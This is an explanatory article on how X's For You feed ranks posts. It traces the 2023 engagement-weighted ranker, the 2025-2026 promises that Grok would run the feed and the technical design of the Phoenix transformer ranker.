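# How X Uses Grok to Rank Users' Feeds

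## How X ranked posts before Grok

X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, opens by default on a feed called For You. The feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from accounts they don't, and software called a recommender system picks and orders the posts for each person. In March 2026 X announced that Grok, the artificial intelligence (AI) of its sister company xAI, would choose what appears there, and press reports took this to mean the end of ranking by likes and reposts. Whether those reports were right depends partly on how the feed worked before. The earlier system is unusually well documented because in March 2023, the year after Elon Musk bought the company, it published a large part of its ranking code along with a plain description.

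### From newest first to most relevant

Twitter at first listed posts from newest to oldest. It later began ranking them by relevance using deep learning, a technique in which a many-layered network of simple calculations learns patterns from examples. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* lists a post's age, its total interactions and the reader's past engagement with its author among the main factors in that ranking. Engagement means any recorded reaction to a post, including likes, replies, blocks and reports.

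Twitter explained on the blog of the machine-learning library TensorFlow (2019) that a relevance model scored every post under consideration for a user's feed by predicting how relevant that user would find it. *Privacy-Aware Recommender Systems Challenge on Twitter's Home Timeline* (2020) offered researchers 160 million samples from the feed for a contest to predict whether a given user would like, reply to, retweet (now "repost") or quote a given post. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) explained that the predictions in the live feed drew on a post's content, such as its inferred topic, and on past behaviour. Users of the phone apps could switch back to seeing the newest posts first, but the setting reverted to the ranked feed after a period of inactivity.

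Twitter was already using machine learning to predict individual readers' reactions years before Musk took over. The 2023 release shows in much more detail how the company used those predictions.

### Fetching the candidates

In 2023 users posted roughly 500 million times a day, and the For You feed had to narrow these to a handful for each person. Twitter described a pipeline, in which each step works on the output of the one before. The software fetched candidate posts, predicted how the user would react to each, combined the predictions into one score per post, applied filters and adjustments, and sent the result to the user's device with ads. The pipeline ran about 5 billion times a day and took less than 1.5 seconds on average.

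The fetching step pulled about 1,500 candidates from a pool of hundreds of millions of posts. On average, half of the feed came from accounts the user followed, which the company called in-network posts, and half came from other accounts, which it called out-of-network posts. For the in-network half, a model named Real Graph estimated how likely the user was to interact with each author. A light ranker then put those authors' posts in a preliminary order, using little computation. This ranker was a logistic regression, which multiplies numbers describing a post by learned weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Twitter said it had last trained this model several years earlier.

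Good posts from strangers are harder to find. One method picked posts that people the user followed, or people with similar interests, had recently engaged with, and it supplied about 15% of the posts in the feed. A larger share came from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent users and posts. Similar users and posts lie close together, so software can search for posts near a given user. Twitter's best-known embedding system, SimClusters, divided users into 145,000 overlapping communities, ranging from circles of friends with a few thousand members to audiences for news or pop culture with hundreds of millions. The system placed each post according to how popular it currently was in each community, so a post that many fans of Korean pop liked was placed near other fans of Korean pop, regardless of its text.

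### Predicting reactions and adding them up

All of the roughly 1,500 candidates then went to the heavy ranker, a neural network with about 48 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). For each candidate, it used thousands of facts about the post, its author and the reader to estimate the probability of each of ten possible reactions. Twitter trained it continuously on users' interactions with posts. In a commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the whole system a standard engagement prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use.

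The heavy ranker had little information about what a post said. Its inputs were mostly social signals, such as who had interacted with whom, according to *Awesome Twitter Algo*, Brigadir and Boykis's annotated guide to the release. The ranker did not use an embedding of a post's content, so it could learn that a reader tends to reply to a certain author without modeling what the two were discussing.

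To turn ten probabilities into one score, the software multiplied each by a weight and added up the products:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

Here p is the predicted probability of a reaction and w is the weight the company gave that reaction. The table below lists the weights that Brigadir and Boykis recorded at the release, plus the later value for replies.

| Predicted reaction of this viewer | Weight |
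|---|---|
| Likes the post | 0.5 |
| Reposts it | 1 |
| Replies to it | 27 at release, then 13.5 |
| Replies, and the author engages with the reply | 75 |
| Opens the author's profile and likes or replies to a post | 12 |
| Opens the conversation and likes or replies to a post there | 11 |
| Opens the conversation and stays at least two minutes | 11 |
| Watches at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Asks to see less, or mutes or blocks the author | −74 |
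| Reports the post | −369 |

The system counted only the more probable of the two reactions that involve opening the conversation. Published accounts of the 2023 system give two different weights for a reply because the company soon replaced its first set of numbers, as Landian News reported in *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) uses the later value, 13.5, in its reconstruction of the system.

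In a hypothetical example, the model predicts that a viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying. With the later weights, these predictions add 0.05, 0.02 and 0.135, for a score of 0.205. Post B has a 20% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a repost and a 0.1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.1435. Post A ranks higher although the viewer is half as likely to like it. If the model also predicted a 0.1% chance that the viewer would report post A, that would subtract 0.369 from its score and put it far below post B.

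The weight of 0.5 applied to the chance that one particular viewer would like the post, so the same post could get quite different scores for two people at the same moment. The number of likes a post had already collected was not a term in the sum. It could affect the prediction, but only as one input among thousands. The feed was already using AI to predict likes before 2026, so X's changes that year were not a switch from counting likes to using AI.

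People still chose the weights, however. Li and Gao distinguish the predictions, which are forecasts, from the weights, which reflect the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. They also point out that adding the weighted predictions together makes reactions interchangeable at a fixed rate. Under the later weights, the probability of a reply counted 27 times as much as the same probability of a like, so a post that few people would answer could make up the difference with quick likes. The release does not describe how the company chose its weights. Twitter had to publish them separately because they were not kept in the code, since, as Narayanan noted, they need frequent adjustment.

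### Adjusting the score

Engineers also wrote heuristics that adjusted the ranking produced by the scores. Heuristics are fixed rules, as opposed to patterns that a model learns from data. One of them kept a single author from filling the screen. In the code that Brigadir and Boykis annotated, an author's first post kept its full score, the second kept 62.5%, the third about 44%, and so on towards a floor of 25%. Another rule multiplied the scores of out-of-network posts by 0.75. The software also dropped posts from accounts that the user had blocked or muted.

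The rule that drew the most attention multiplied the scores of authors who subscribed to Twitter Blue, the company's paid tier, by 4 for viewers in their network and by 2 for others. Narayanan warned against reading this as a two- to fourfold gain in audience. How much a higher score increases a post's reach depends on the competing posts and on how users respond once they see it, and only the company could measure that.

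His warning applies to the whole release. Twitter withheld the trained models and the data behind them, citing users' privacy, so outsiders could see how Twitter scored posts but could not calculate the score of a real post for a particular user.

### Grok and the companies behind it

Twitter released this code before Grok existed. Grok, which most people know as a chatbot, is xAI's family of large language models. These are programs that learn to read and write by training on huge amounts of text. xAI launched the first version, Grok-1, in November 2023, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the rocket company filed before selling shares to the public.

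The same filing describes how the companies came together. Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022 and later renamed it X, as AP's *From rockets to brain implants* (2026) recounts. xAI, another of Musk's companies, acquired X on 28 March 2025. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, and so now owns both X and Grok. xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).

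These deals give X's owner a commercial interest in linking the feed to Grok. SpaceX told investors that X serves as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI business. It counted about 550 million monthly users across X and Grok at the end of March 2026, about 117 million of whom used Grok's AI features. This commercial interest is a reason to compare the company's announcements with its code, though it isn't evidence that the company misdescribes the feed.

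Grok's language models use a neural network design called the transformer, which relates the items in a sequence to one another. In a language model, the items are words or pieces of words. When the network processes "bank", it can use the word "river" earlier in the sentence to determine which meaning applies. The items can also be posts that a user has liked, replied to or scrolled past, and the transformer can learn to predict what the user will do with the next one. A company can therefore train its language model's design on clicks instead of text, which produces a network that cannot read text.

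### Two meanings of "Grok ranks the feed"

This is why the claim that Grok ranks the feed is ambiguous. It could mean that the Grok language model reads posts and that its judgement of their content affects who sees them. The model might label a post as spam or assign it a topic before anyone has reacted to it. This is at least partly true. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the code that X released in 2025 and found that the company had brought the Grok language model into moderation, annotation and ranking.

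The claim could also mean that X has replaced the old heavy ranker with a network that uses Grok's transformer design but learns from users' reactions. X calls its version Phoenix. Such a network would do the same job as the 2023 ranker, probably better, and would depend just as much on likes, replies and reposts, because it is trained to predict them. Li and Gao note that the system X published in January 2026 has a transformer-based ranker and still adds up weighted predictions.

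Both descriptions can be true of different parts of the software, but they have very different consequences. If a language model's evaluation of posts decided the order of the feed, users' reactions might matter less, and the model's assessments of content would matter a great deal. If the ranker is instead a transformer trained on reactions, the press reports about the end of engagement metrics are mostly wrong.

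The computation required is a reason to be cautious about the claim that Grok reads everything for everyone. At 2023 volumes, scoring 1,500 candidate posts in each of 5 billion daily runs meant 7.5 trillion scores a day. A language model that read each new post once and stored its assessment would need only about 500 million readings a day, some 15,000 times fewer. That would be far more practical, but every viewer would get the same assessment of a post, so another part of the system would still have to tailor the feed to each person. Determining which arrangement X uses, and for which decisions, requires evidence of what each model takes as input, what X trained it to predict, and how far its output can move a post up or down.

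## What X announced and what followed

Musk and Nikita Bier, X's head of product from mid-2025 until August 2026, announced the move to Grok in short posts on X over more than a year. They gave deadlines for many of their promises. They rarely specified whether "Grok" meant the language model or the ranker that borrows its design, and news outlets often supplied their own explanations.

### A feed that would be "purely AI"

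In May 2025 Musk described a plan to run X's recommendations on a "lightweight version of Grok". The phrase could refer to either one.

That September, Bier wrote that X wanted people to get away from "the mainstream algo and the political crusades" and find a niche where "friendly, relevant people" would join in. He said that anyone still seeing videos of gas station fights had an account that was "not ramped up yet". Musk then announced the first deadlines. The trade publication Social Media Today quoted him as saying, "The algorithm will be purely AI by November." He also promised to publish the code every two weeks or so and, by December at the latest, to let users adjust their feeds by asking Grok.

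Tubefilter's *What would happen if you could talk directly to the recommendation algorithm?* (2025) noted that Musk did not explain how "purely AI" would differ from the machine learning that most platforms already use. Twitter had ranked posts with a neural network for years, so the promise would be new only if X meant to remove something else, such as the engineers' fixed rules. Bier's comment about accounts ramping up suggests that the system learns from each user's behaviour, since a new account has little behaviour to learn from. Social Media Today expected this to be hard on X, where, it wrote, 80% of users never comment or engage at all. A model can still learn from how long these users look at a post.

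Musk was more specific on 17 October, writing that X aimed to delete all heuristics within four to six weeks (between 14 and 28 November), according to IBTimes UK's *Is Elon Musk About to Let AI Run X?* He added that Grok would "literally read every post and watch every video", more than 100 million a day, so that the feed could show each person what was most likely to interest them.

This statement describes a language model at work more clearly than anything else Musk said about the feed. According to Social Media Today, X reported 100 million original posts a day in 2023, plus 100 million replies and 300 million quote posts and reposts. Musk's figure matches only the original posts, so "every post" may not have included replies.

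He also justified the change by saying that Grok would help with a problem faced by users with new or small accounts, "where you post something great, but nobody sees it". This is a sensible use for a language model, because a new post from an account with few followers has hardly any reactions for a ranker to use. A language model can recognise a post about beekeeping as soon as it appears, and the software can then show it to people who like beekeeping. But X still needs to know what people have engaged with before to find out who likes beekeeping, so using Grok this way adds to engagement prediction rather than replacing it.

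IBTimes UK went well beyond what Musk wrote. Its headline referred to a rumoured end of human moderation, and its summary described X as removing all human rules and oversight. The Musk post that Social Media Today quoted was about recommendations and did not mention moderation.

In the meantime, X did deliver a related change to the separate Following feed, which shows only posts from accounts the user follows. Musk wrote, "Posts of people you follow are now ranked by Grok". X said the feed now sorted posts by "predicted engagement and relevance to you", and Social Media Today quoted both statements. So even before the March announcement, when Musk said that Grok ranked a feed, X could mean that the software ranked it by predicted engagement.

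### January 2026: the code and a "dumb" algorithm

After the November deadlines passed, Musk promised on 10 January 2026 to publish within seven days all the code that recommends posts and advertisements. He also promised to repeat this every four weeks, with notes explaining the changes. The marketing news site PPC Land dates the release to 20 January, three days after the deadline.

X's engineers described the system more carefully than Musk had. In a post reproduced by SQ Magazine (2026), they announced an algorithm "powered by the same transformer architecture as xAI's Grok model". That wording describes the network's design and does not imply that the network reads posts. X wrote in the documentation that the system "relies entirely" on a "Grok-based transformer", which learns what is relevant from users' engagement.

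Outside commentators accepted X's account. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, one expert argued that Musk no longer needed programmers to write his worldview into the algorithm, because it was enough for the AI to have learned that anger keeps people on the platform. Experiments are needed to establish whether the feed has that effect. The argument depends on a model that learns from people's interactions, as X had just described.

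In the same documentation, which the newsletter helloai quoted, X claimed to have eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that engineers design for the model, such as a count of how often two users have interacted. Removing these features was a large change from the 2023 ranker, which had thousands of inputs. Musk had promised to delete all heuristics, but nearly two months after his deadline X claimed to have eliminated only most of them.

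That January, Musk wrote, "We know this algorithm is dumb and needs major improvements", adding that at least the public could watch X struggle to improve it, which he said no other platform would dare to allow. He was admitting the algorithm's flaws and advertising X's openness at the same time. He wrote this two months after the date by which he had said the algorithm would be purely AI.

### The March announcement

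Late on Thursday 19 March 2026, Musk announced that X would roll out a major update to its recommendation algorithm the following week and publish the code at the same time. The date comes from Basenor's *X Recommendation Algorithm Gets Major Update* (2026), a post on a Tesla accessories shop's blog.

Most reports repeated phrases from Bier's announcement. He wrote, "The full power of Grok on the algorithm launches next week", and called it "the most important change we've done on X". The Technology Express' *X to Roll Out Grok AI Recommendation Algorithm Next Week* dates this post only to a Thursday, which may have been 19 March, the day of Musk's post, or 26 March. The launch was due between 23 and 29 March if Bier wrote on the earlier date, or between 30 March and 5 April if he wrote on the later one, in which case Musk's launch had already slipped by a week. On 26 March, *Elon Musk's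 X to Integrate Grok AI into Core Recommendation Algorithm* (Smith, 2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, still placed the launch in the following week.

Bier didn't mention likes, reposts, follows or any other measure of engagement in either sentence, or say what Grok would do or replace. "The full power of Grok" might mean that a language model would start to judge posts, that X would train a larger ranker of the kind it had published in January, or both.

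### What the press added

The claim about engagement metrics came from the coverage. The Technology Express wrote that X was "moving away from traditional engagement-based ranking signals such as likes, reposts, and follows" and would "rely entirely on AI-driven content analysis". The site did not put either statement in quotation marks or attribute it to anyone at X. The same article later cited the January documentation, in which the transformer learns relevance from user engagement. The two passages contradict each other, unless X had reversed its design in two months without announcing it.

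The error is understandable because Musk had promised in October that Grok would read every post, and X's documentation used the words "relies entirely" about a transformer with Grok in its name. A reporter who knew Grok as a chatbot could reasonably conclude that a chatbot would read posts and ignore likes. Smith likewise presented the change as a test of whether a large language model could understand what users want. But Basenor, writing about the same announcement a week earlier, correctly described the ranking step, in which a transformer orders posts by predicted likes, replies, reposts and clicks.

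Bier also explained ranking in terms of users' reactions. In a public argument in 2026, reproduced by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, the statistician Nate Silver complained that a New York Times post linking to original reporting on Iran had drawn 94 likes and 33 reposts in 45 minutes, though the account had 53 million followers. Bier answered that the article was behind a paywall, and that if only 0.1% of users can get value from something, "it will organically rank lower". He was describing a system in which a post sinks because few people respond to it, whereas a system that ranked posts by Grok's judgement of their content could have placed a well-reported article high even if few people could open it.

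Bier maintained that X had stopped penalising links in 2025, and thezvi cites a small test by the writer Philippe Lemoine that supports him. Lemoine found that posts with links still tended to do badly, because the feed measures what people do on X and readers who follow a link leave the site. Removing a rule against links can therefore leave much of its effect in place if the model's training target favours keeping people on X.

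The code remained the best evidence against the press account long after March. In December 2026, Mick, a user who reviews each release with help from the AI model Claude, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a predicted like still added to a post's score, with a weight of 0.708.

The same misreading appeared again after Musk announced two further changes on 20 October 2026. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presented them as a move away from relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies. X could not have been relying on those signals in October if it had dropped them in March. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), X was developing models that would better predict how long people view a post and whether they read to the end. Those are also predictions of users' behaviour, so X would be adding to the kinds of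 engagement it predicts.

### Whether the change went live

X probably did launch something close to the promised date. The blogger thezvi, writing in July, puts the release of Phoenix "around April 1", which fits Bier's "next week" if he posted on 26 March. This is one person's estimate, and it does not establish what changed. X had already published a ranker with a Grok-style transformer in January, so the spring launch can't have introduced that design. It may have brought a larger model, newly trained weights or more use of the Grok language model. thezvi judged that the new system responded much faster to what users engaged with, while "the core looks like it is largely the same as always".

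X does not appear to have published the code on launch day. A history of the releases by the developer nisalrenuja (2026) lists none between 20 January and a major update on 15 May, about six weeks after the launch. On Musk's four-week schedule, four releases would have been due between those dates. However, thezvi links to an analysis of "the April version" by the researcher Jonathan Stray, so X may have made a smaller update in between, or Stray may have been describing the live feed.

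The delay weakens the promise. When a company publishes code on the day of a launch, outsiders can compare changes in the feed with changes in the code. By 15 May, X could have altered the system several times, so the release could not show what had gone live in the spring.

X still used some fixed rules in December 2026, more than a year after Musk promised to delete all heuristics. Mick found that the feed drops posts older than 48 hours and that X boosts new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers. The software can show these posts to strangers at around the sixteenth place in their feeds, and the boost lasts for a post's first two hours or 200 views. Musk brought in Grok to find good posts from small accounts by reading them, and X ended up also helping those accounts with a fixed rule. The rule may well work, but its existence suggests that the learned system had not solved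 the problem by itself.

### "A complete overhaul"

Less than three months after the launch, Musk publicly agreed that the algorithm needed replacing. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had complained in June 2026 that X felt more aggressive and more like Reddit than ever, and that the algorithm encouraged it. Karpathy later deleted the post. Musk replied, "We need a complete overhaul of the algorithm", according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm*. A one-sentence reply is not a plan, and Musk often exaggerates, but his statement is hard to reconcile with Bier's description of the spring launch as X's most important change.

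Bier explained more usefully what had gone wrong. He said the old algorithm had an explicit source of posts that a user's friends had liked. The new one could infer which of those posts a user would want, but it showed less from friends of friends overall. He thought X needed to show posts that preserve long-term relationships instead of optimising only for consumption, because strong content brings people in but emotional connection keeps them. His criticism applies to the target X had trained its model to hit, so a better model trained on the same target would not fix the problem. Around the same time, on 25 June, Bier showed prototypes of feeds that users could adjust with prompts and sliders, a feature Musk had promised by December 2025.

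On 13 July, Bier made a more concrete admission. He announced "a small tweak" to make users' posts more visible to their mutuals, meaning people who follow each other, and wrote, "We noticed this data was missing from the algo". The missing data had made friends appear less often in people's replies, and the reply section had come to feel like a "battleground" full of strangers. Bier hoped the change would also help clusters form around shared interests, which many users had asked for. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes his statement in full, and *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) helps to confirm the date.

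MediaPost's *X* (2026) called this a coding glitch that X had fixed, and Hutchinson supposed that the data had dropped out of the code. Bier's wording leaves open the possibility that the data was lost when X removed the ranker's hand-engineered features, all of which it said in January were gone. Whether two people follow each other is the sort of fact that engineers would once have given the ranker as such a feature. In either case, a learned ranker can use only the information its engineers supply, and for some time nobody at X noticed that this information was missing.

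Some evidence suggests that the tweak had an effect. Twitter reported in 2023 that half of the feed came from accounts the user followed. In February 2026, Stray had an AI agent count the posts in his own feed and got 16%, and two people who repeated the count on their feeds got 5% and 11%. thezvi found 27% in April and 37% of the first 300 items in July, just after Bier's announcement. The February and April figures come from different people, so they can't show that the spring launch raised the share. The April and July figures come from the same account and are consistent with Bier's statement, but the share in one person's feed can change by ten points in three months for many reasons. thezvi also quotes other users who said their feeds had suddenly filled with almost nothing but mutuals, and a few wanted some strangers back.

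Two days after the mutuals post, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase and invite outsiders to verify it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Bier left his post as head of product before this was done. *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining* (Bell, 2026) reported his departure on 5 August, and *Head of Product at X steps down* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that he remained as an advisor.

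Later that month Bier responded to coverage of a study that linked the feed to posts designed to provoke. According to 404 Media, he confirmed that X had once set the algorithm to favour replies, but added, "This is no longer true." The 2023 weights support the first claim, since a predicted reply then counted at least 27 times as much as a predicted like. The second claim is harder to assess. It may have been accurate in August, since X can change a weight at any time, but by December Mick found a weight of 20 on replies between mutuals, about 28 times the weight of a like. X was again rewarding at least some replies heavily, perhaps because of the relationships Bier had wanted to protect.

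### What X's figures can show

Musk gave only one number for Grok's reading of posts, "100M+ per day," and he was describing a plan. The number doesn't show how Grok's reading would affect a post's position, because a model could read 100 million posts a day and affect only the few that it marks as spam.

The audience figures are no more informative. X has claimed 600 million monthly users, somewhat more than SpaceX later counted for X and Grok together, but neither figure measures how many people read the For You feed. Social Media Today raised this objection in October 2025, when users could still avoid the new algorithm by making Following their default feed. X has since made the app open on For You, even for people who last closed it on Following. More people therefore see For You, but a high count of its readers would partly reflect that default and would be weak evidence that they like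 what Grok picks.

Musk and Bier claimed that Grok would help small accounts. This is a reasonable hope, but their posts about the change included no test results to support it. To show that the new ranker was an improvement, X would need to compare it with the old one. It could randomly assign users to one or the other, as large platforms routinely do, and report how long users stayed, how satisfied they were, and what share of views went to small accounts.

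### Promises and outcomes

| Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A "purely AI" algorithm | November 2025 | Musk did not define the term; X published a transformer-based ranker on 20 January 2026 |
| Code every two weeks or so | From September 2025 | Missed; the next dated release came in January 2026 |
| Delete all heuristics | 14–28 November 2025 | X claimed "most" in January 2026; some fixed rules remained in December 2026 |
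| Grok reads every post and watches every video | No separate date | Unconfirmed; X has given a target of 100 million a day but no count |
| Users adjust the feed by asking Grok | December 2025 at the latest | Bier was still showing prototypes in June 2026 |
| New code within seven days, then every four weeks | 17 January 2026, then from February | 20 January, then 15 May |
| "The full power of Grok on the algorithm" | Between 23 March and 5 April 2026 | Probably live around 1 April; what changed is unclear |
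| Code on the day of that launch | Same | No dated release until 15 May |

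## How the Grok-derived model finds posts and predicts reactions

The code X published in 2026 gives a fairly firm answer about which Grok ranks the feed. A request for a viewer's feed passes through several programs, and the answer depends on what information each one receives.

### From opening the app to a pool of candidates

A program called Home Mixer assembles the feed. It starts by fetching the viewer's recent reactions and the list of accounts they follow, according to *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the main README (explanatory file) in X's repository. By May 2026, Home Mixer also fetched the topics the viewer follows, their IP address, the posts it had already served them and data on mutuals.

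Home Mixer then collects candidate posts from several sources at once. Thunder, a store of recent posts, supplies the in-network ones, which come from accounts the viewer follows. It holds the last 48 hours of posts, according to codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*. Because Thunder keeps these posts in memory, filed by author, Home Mixer can gather them without querying an external database. Each lookup takes less than a thousandth of a second.

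Out-of-network posts are harder to find because there are millions of them and the viewer has supplied no list of authors to start from. Bekavac and Mayer found about 35 sources for these posts in the September 2025 code. The January 2026 code had one, a search by Phoenix. The May release added more sources, including one based on topics. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, in August Phoenix shared the search with SimClusters, the community-based system that Twitter described in 2023.

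Home Mixer next attaches details to every candidate, including its text, images or video, and the author's name and verification status. It discards duplicates, posts that are too old, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing words the viewer has muted. The feed software therefore has each post's text before ranking begins, but it doesn't necessarily pass that text to the ranker.

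According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted analysis of the August code, the pool contains a few thousand posts. After ranking, the software selects 50 and shows 35, leaving 15 spare in case later safety checks remove some.

### Searching with two towers

Phoenix handles both retrieval and ranking. Retrieval narrows millions of posts to hundreds or thousands, and ranking then predicts how the viewer will react to each of those. Retrieval has to use little compute, so X uses a two-tower model, a common design in which one network represents the viewer as an embedding and a separate network does the same for each post.

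When a request arrives, the user tower, a transformer, turns the viewer's identity and recent reactions into one list of numbers. *01 System Overview*, a lecture on the early code, explains that the candidate tower is a simpler network. X can run it on each post in advance because its output doesn't depend on the viewer.

To compare a viewer with a post, the software takes the dot product of their embeddings. It multiplies the two lists of numbers position by position and adds up the products. In a made-up example with two numbers per embedding, the user tower gives a viewer the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The dot product with post A, at (0.6, 0.8), is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The table shows the viewer's dot products with four posts, first with this embedding and then a week later, after new reactions have moved it to (0, 1).

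| Post | Embedding | Viewer at (0.8, 0.6) | Same viewer later, at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | −0.80 |
| D | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.28 | 0.60 |

If Phoenix fetched two posts, it would choose A and B at first, and A and D a week later. The posts' embeddings stayed the same, so only the viewer's had to be recalculated, which is why the method works for a huge collection of posts.

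Drawn as arrows on a graph, these embeddings all have a length of exactly 1. Phoenix also scales its embeddings to a length of 1. According to Mintlify-hosted documentation of the code, the dot product then measures only how closely two arrows point in the same direction, so a post can't score higher just because its numbers are large. Calculating millions of dot products for every request would still be slow. X's documentation describes an approximate search instead, which quickly finds most of the nearest posts but can miss a few.

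A weakness of this design is that it reduces everything about a viewer to one list of numbers, which can favor posts that mix the viewer's interests over posts about only one of them. codepointer reports that the user tower produces this list by averaging the transformer's outputs. If a viewer's interest in hockey were represented by (1, 0) and an interest in baking by (0, 1), the average, scaled to length 1, would be about (0.71, 0.71). A post only about hockey would then score 0.71, while a post halfway between the two subjects would score 1. Real embeddings have many more numbers, and the transformer processes the history before the averaging, so the problem is probably much milder in practice. Still, unlike the ranker, retrieval never compares a post with the viewer's individual reactions.

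### Turning identifiers into embeddings

Both towers need numbers to start from, and the code identifies a post only by its ID. The usual solution is a table with one row of numbers for each user and each post, which training adjusts. Mintlify's *Design decisions* calculates that with a billion users, ten billion posts and 256 four-byte numbers per row, this table would take up more than 11 terabytes. It would also need new rows every second.

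X uses hash functions to avoid this. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns any ID into a row number in a table of limited size. In the small model that X released in May, the post table has a million rows. Two hash functions each assign a post one row, say rows 412,007 and 88,310. The software looks up both rows, and a learned layer of the network merges them. Users and authors have their own tables, which work the same way.

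Since there are far more posts than rows, some posts have to share rows. Two hash functions assign each post two rows, which makes sharing tolerable because posts that share one row rarely share the other. X's demonstration data contains about 537,000 sports posts. If each had a single row, assigned at random from a million, about 42% of them would share it with another post. With two independent rows each, there is only about a 13% chance that even one pair of posts would share both.

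Hashing also lets X add new posts without ever enlarging the table, because each post gets two existing rows as soon as it is written. But the numbers in those rows come from training on other posts, so at first they contain no information about the new one. X trains the production version of Phoenix continuously on live reactions, which can correct this as people respond. Until then, the author's embedding is more informative if the author already has an audience. For a new author's first post, both embeddings are nearly useless. Musk said Grok would help with this problem by reading posts.

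### How the ranker predicts reactions

The ranker's input is a sequence of people, posts and reactions. Mintlify's *Recsys model* lists what each position contains. The viewer comes first. The viewer's past interactions follow, and each one combines four pieces of information:

- the embedding of the post
- the embedding of its author
- a row of ones and zeros that records which reactions the viewer had
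- the part of X where it happened, such as the For You feed or search

The candidates come last. They carry the same information except for the reactions, which the model has to predict. The small public model has room for 127 past interactions and 64 candidates.

Each layer of the transformer updates every position by mixing in information from other positions. A position is said to "attend" to the ones it draws on, and the model calculates how much to draw on each one. For a candidate post by a basketball reporter, it might draw heavily on two of the viewer's past replies to that reporter and very little on a recipe the viewer liked. For the next candidate in the sequence, a cooking video, it could draw on the recipe instead. The ranker can therefore use different parts of the same history for different posts, which the retrieval step can't do because it represents the viewer with a single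 embedding.

After the last layer, the software calculates a separate number for each kind of reaction to each candidate post and converts it into a probability. Separate outputs are useful because reactions can conflict. A viewer might be likely to reply to a post and also unusually likely to block its author, and a single "relevance" number would not show both.

*01 System Overview* lists 19 outputs in the early code, including likes, replies, reposts, quotes, copied links, new follows, mutes, reports and how long the viewer will stay on the post. The number has grown since Twitter's 2023 ranker, which predicted 10 reactions. Phoenix predicted 13 in the September 2025 code, where Bekavac and Mayer found it switched off by default. In August 2026 it predicted about 60, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. X's engineers were adding new kinds of engagement for the model to predict while the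 press reported that X was moving away from engagement. X still uses weights to combine the predictions.

### Candidate isolation

The small model has room for 64 candidates at a time, so it would need 16 batches to rank 1,000 posts. In an ordinary transformer, candidates in the same batch could attend to one another, so the predicted chance that a viewer likes a post would depend on which other posts were in its batch.

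X prevents this with an attention mask, a grid that specifies which positions can attend to which. Mintlify's *Candidate isolation* quotes the code that builds it. For a viewer with three past actions and two candidates, the code produces the grid below. Each row is a position the model is updating, and the check marks show which positions it can attend to.

| Position to update | Viewer | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Post A | Post B |
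|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – |
| Action 1 | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| Action 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Action 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| Post A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Post B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |

Suppose post A connects to the viewer with a strength of 1, to actions 1, 2 and 3 with strengths of 1, 2 and 4, and to itself with a strength of 2. The total is 10, so the shares are 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 20%. If post A could also attend to post B with a strength of 10, these shares would halve, and half of post A's new value would come from post B. The mask sets post B's share to zero, so replacing post B with any other post would not change post A's calculation.

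Post B can't affect post A indirectly either. Besides itself, post A attends only to the viewer and the three actions. None of those attends to a candidate, so their representations are the same whatever posts are in the batch. This holds at every layer, so post A's final prediction depends only on the viewer, the three actions and post A itself.

X's diagram differs slightly from this grid. *Phoenix* (2026), the README that X published with the model in January, shows the viewer and all past actions attending to each other in both directions, while in the quoted code each attends only to itself and to earlier positions. This affects how the model processes the viewer's history, but candidates are isolated in both versions.

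A post's prediction could still change a little with its slot among the candidates, even though the other posts have no effect on it. The transformer uses rotary position embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between two positions. In the code that Mintlify quotes, candidates are numbered in the same series as past actions, so a post in the last of 64 slots is farther from the viewer's history than it would be in the first. Training may make the difference negligible, but the mask doesn't prevent it.

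Isolation saves a lot of computation because the viewer's history never depends on the candidates, so the model can process it once for a whole batch. In the small model, a full batch has 192 positions (one for the viewer, 127 for the history and 64 for the candidates). Ranking the same 64 posts one at a time would take 64 passes of 129 positions each, or 8,256 positions. Isolation also makes scores easier to reuse. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X stores up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes, and if at least 500 are available when the viewer refreshes the feed, it can skip both the usual search and the ranker.

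The drawback of scoring each candidate separately is that the ranker can't detect when ten of them repeat the same joke, so later steps have to add variety.

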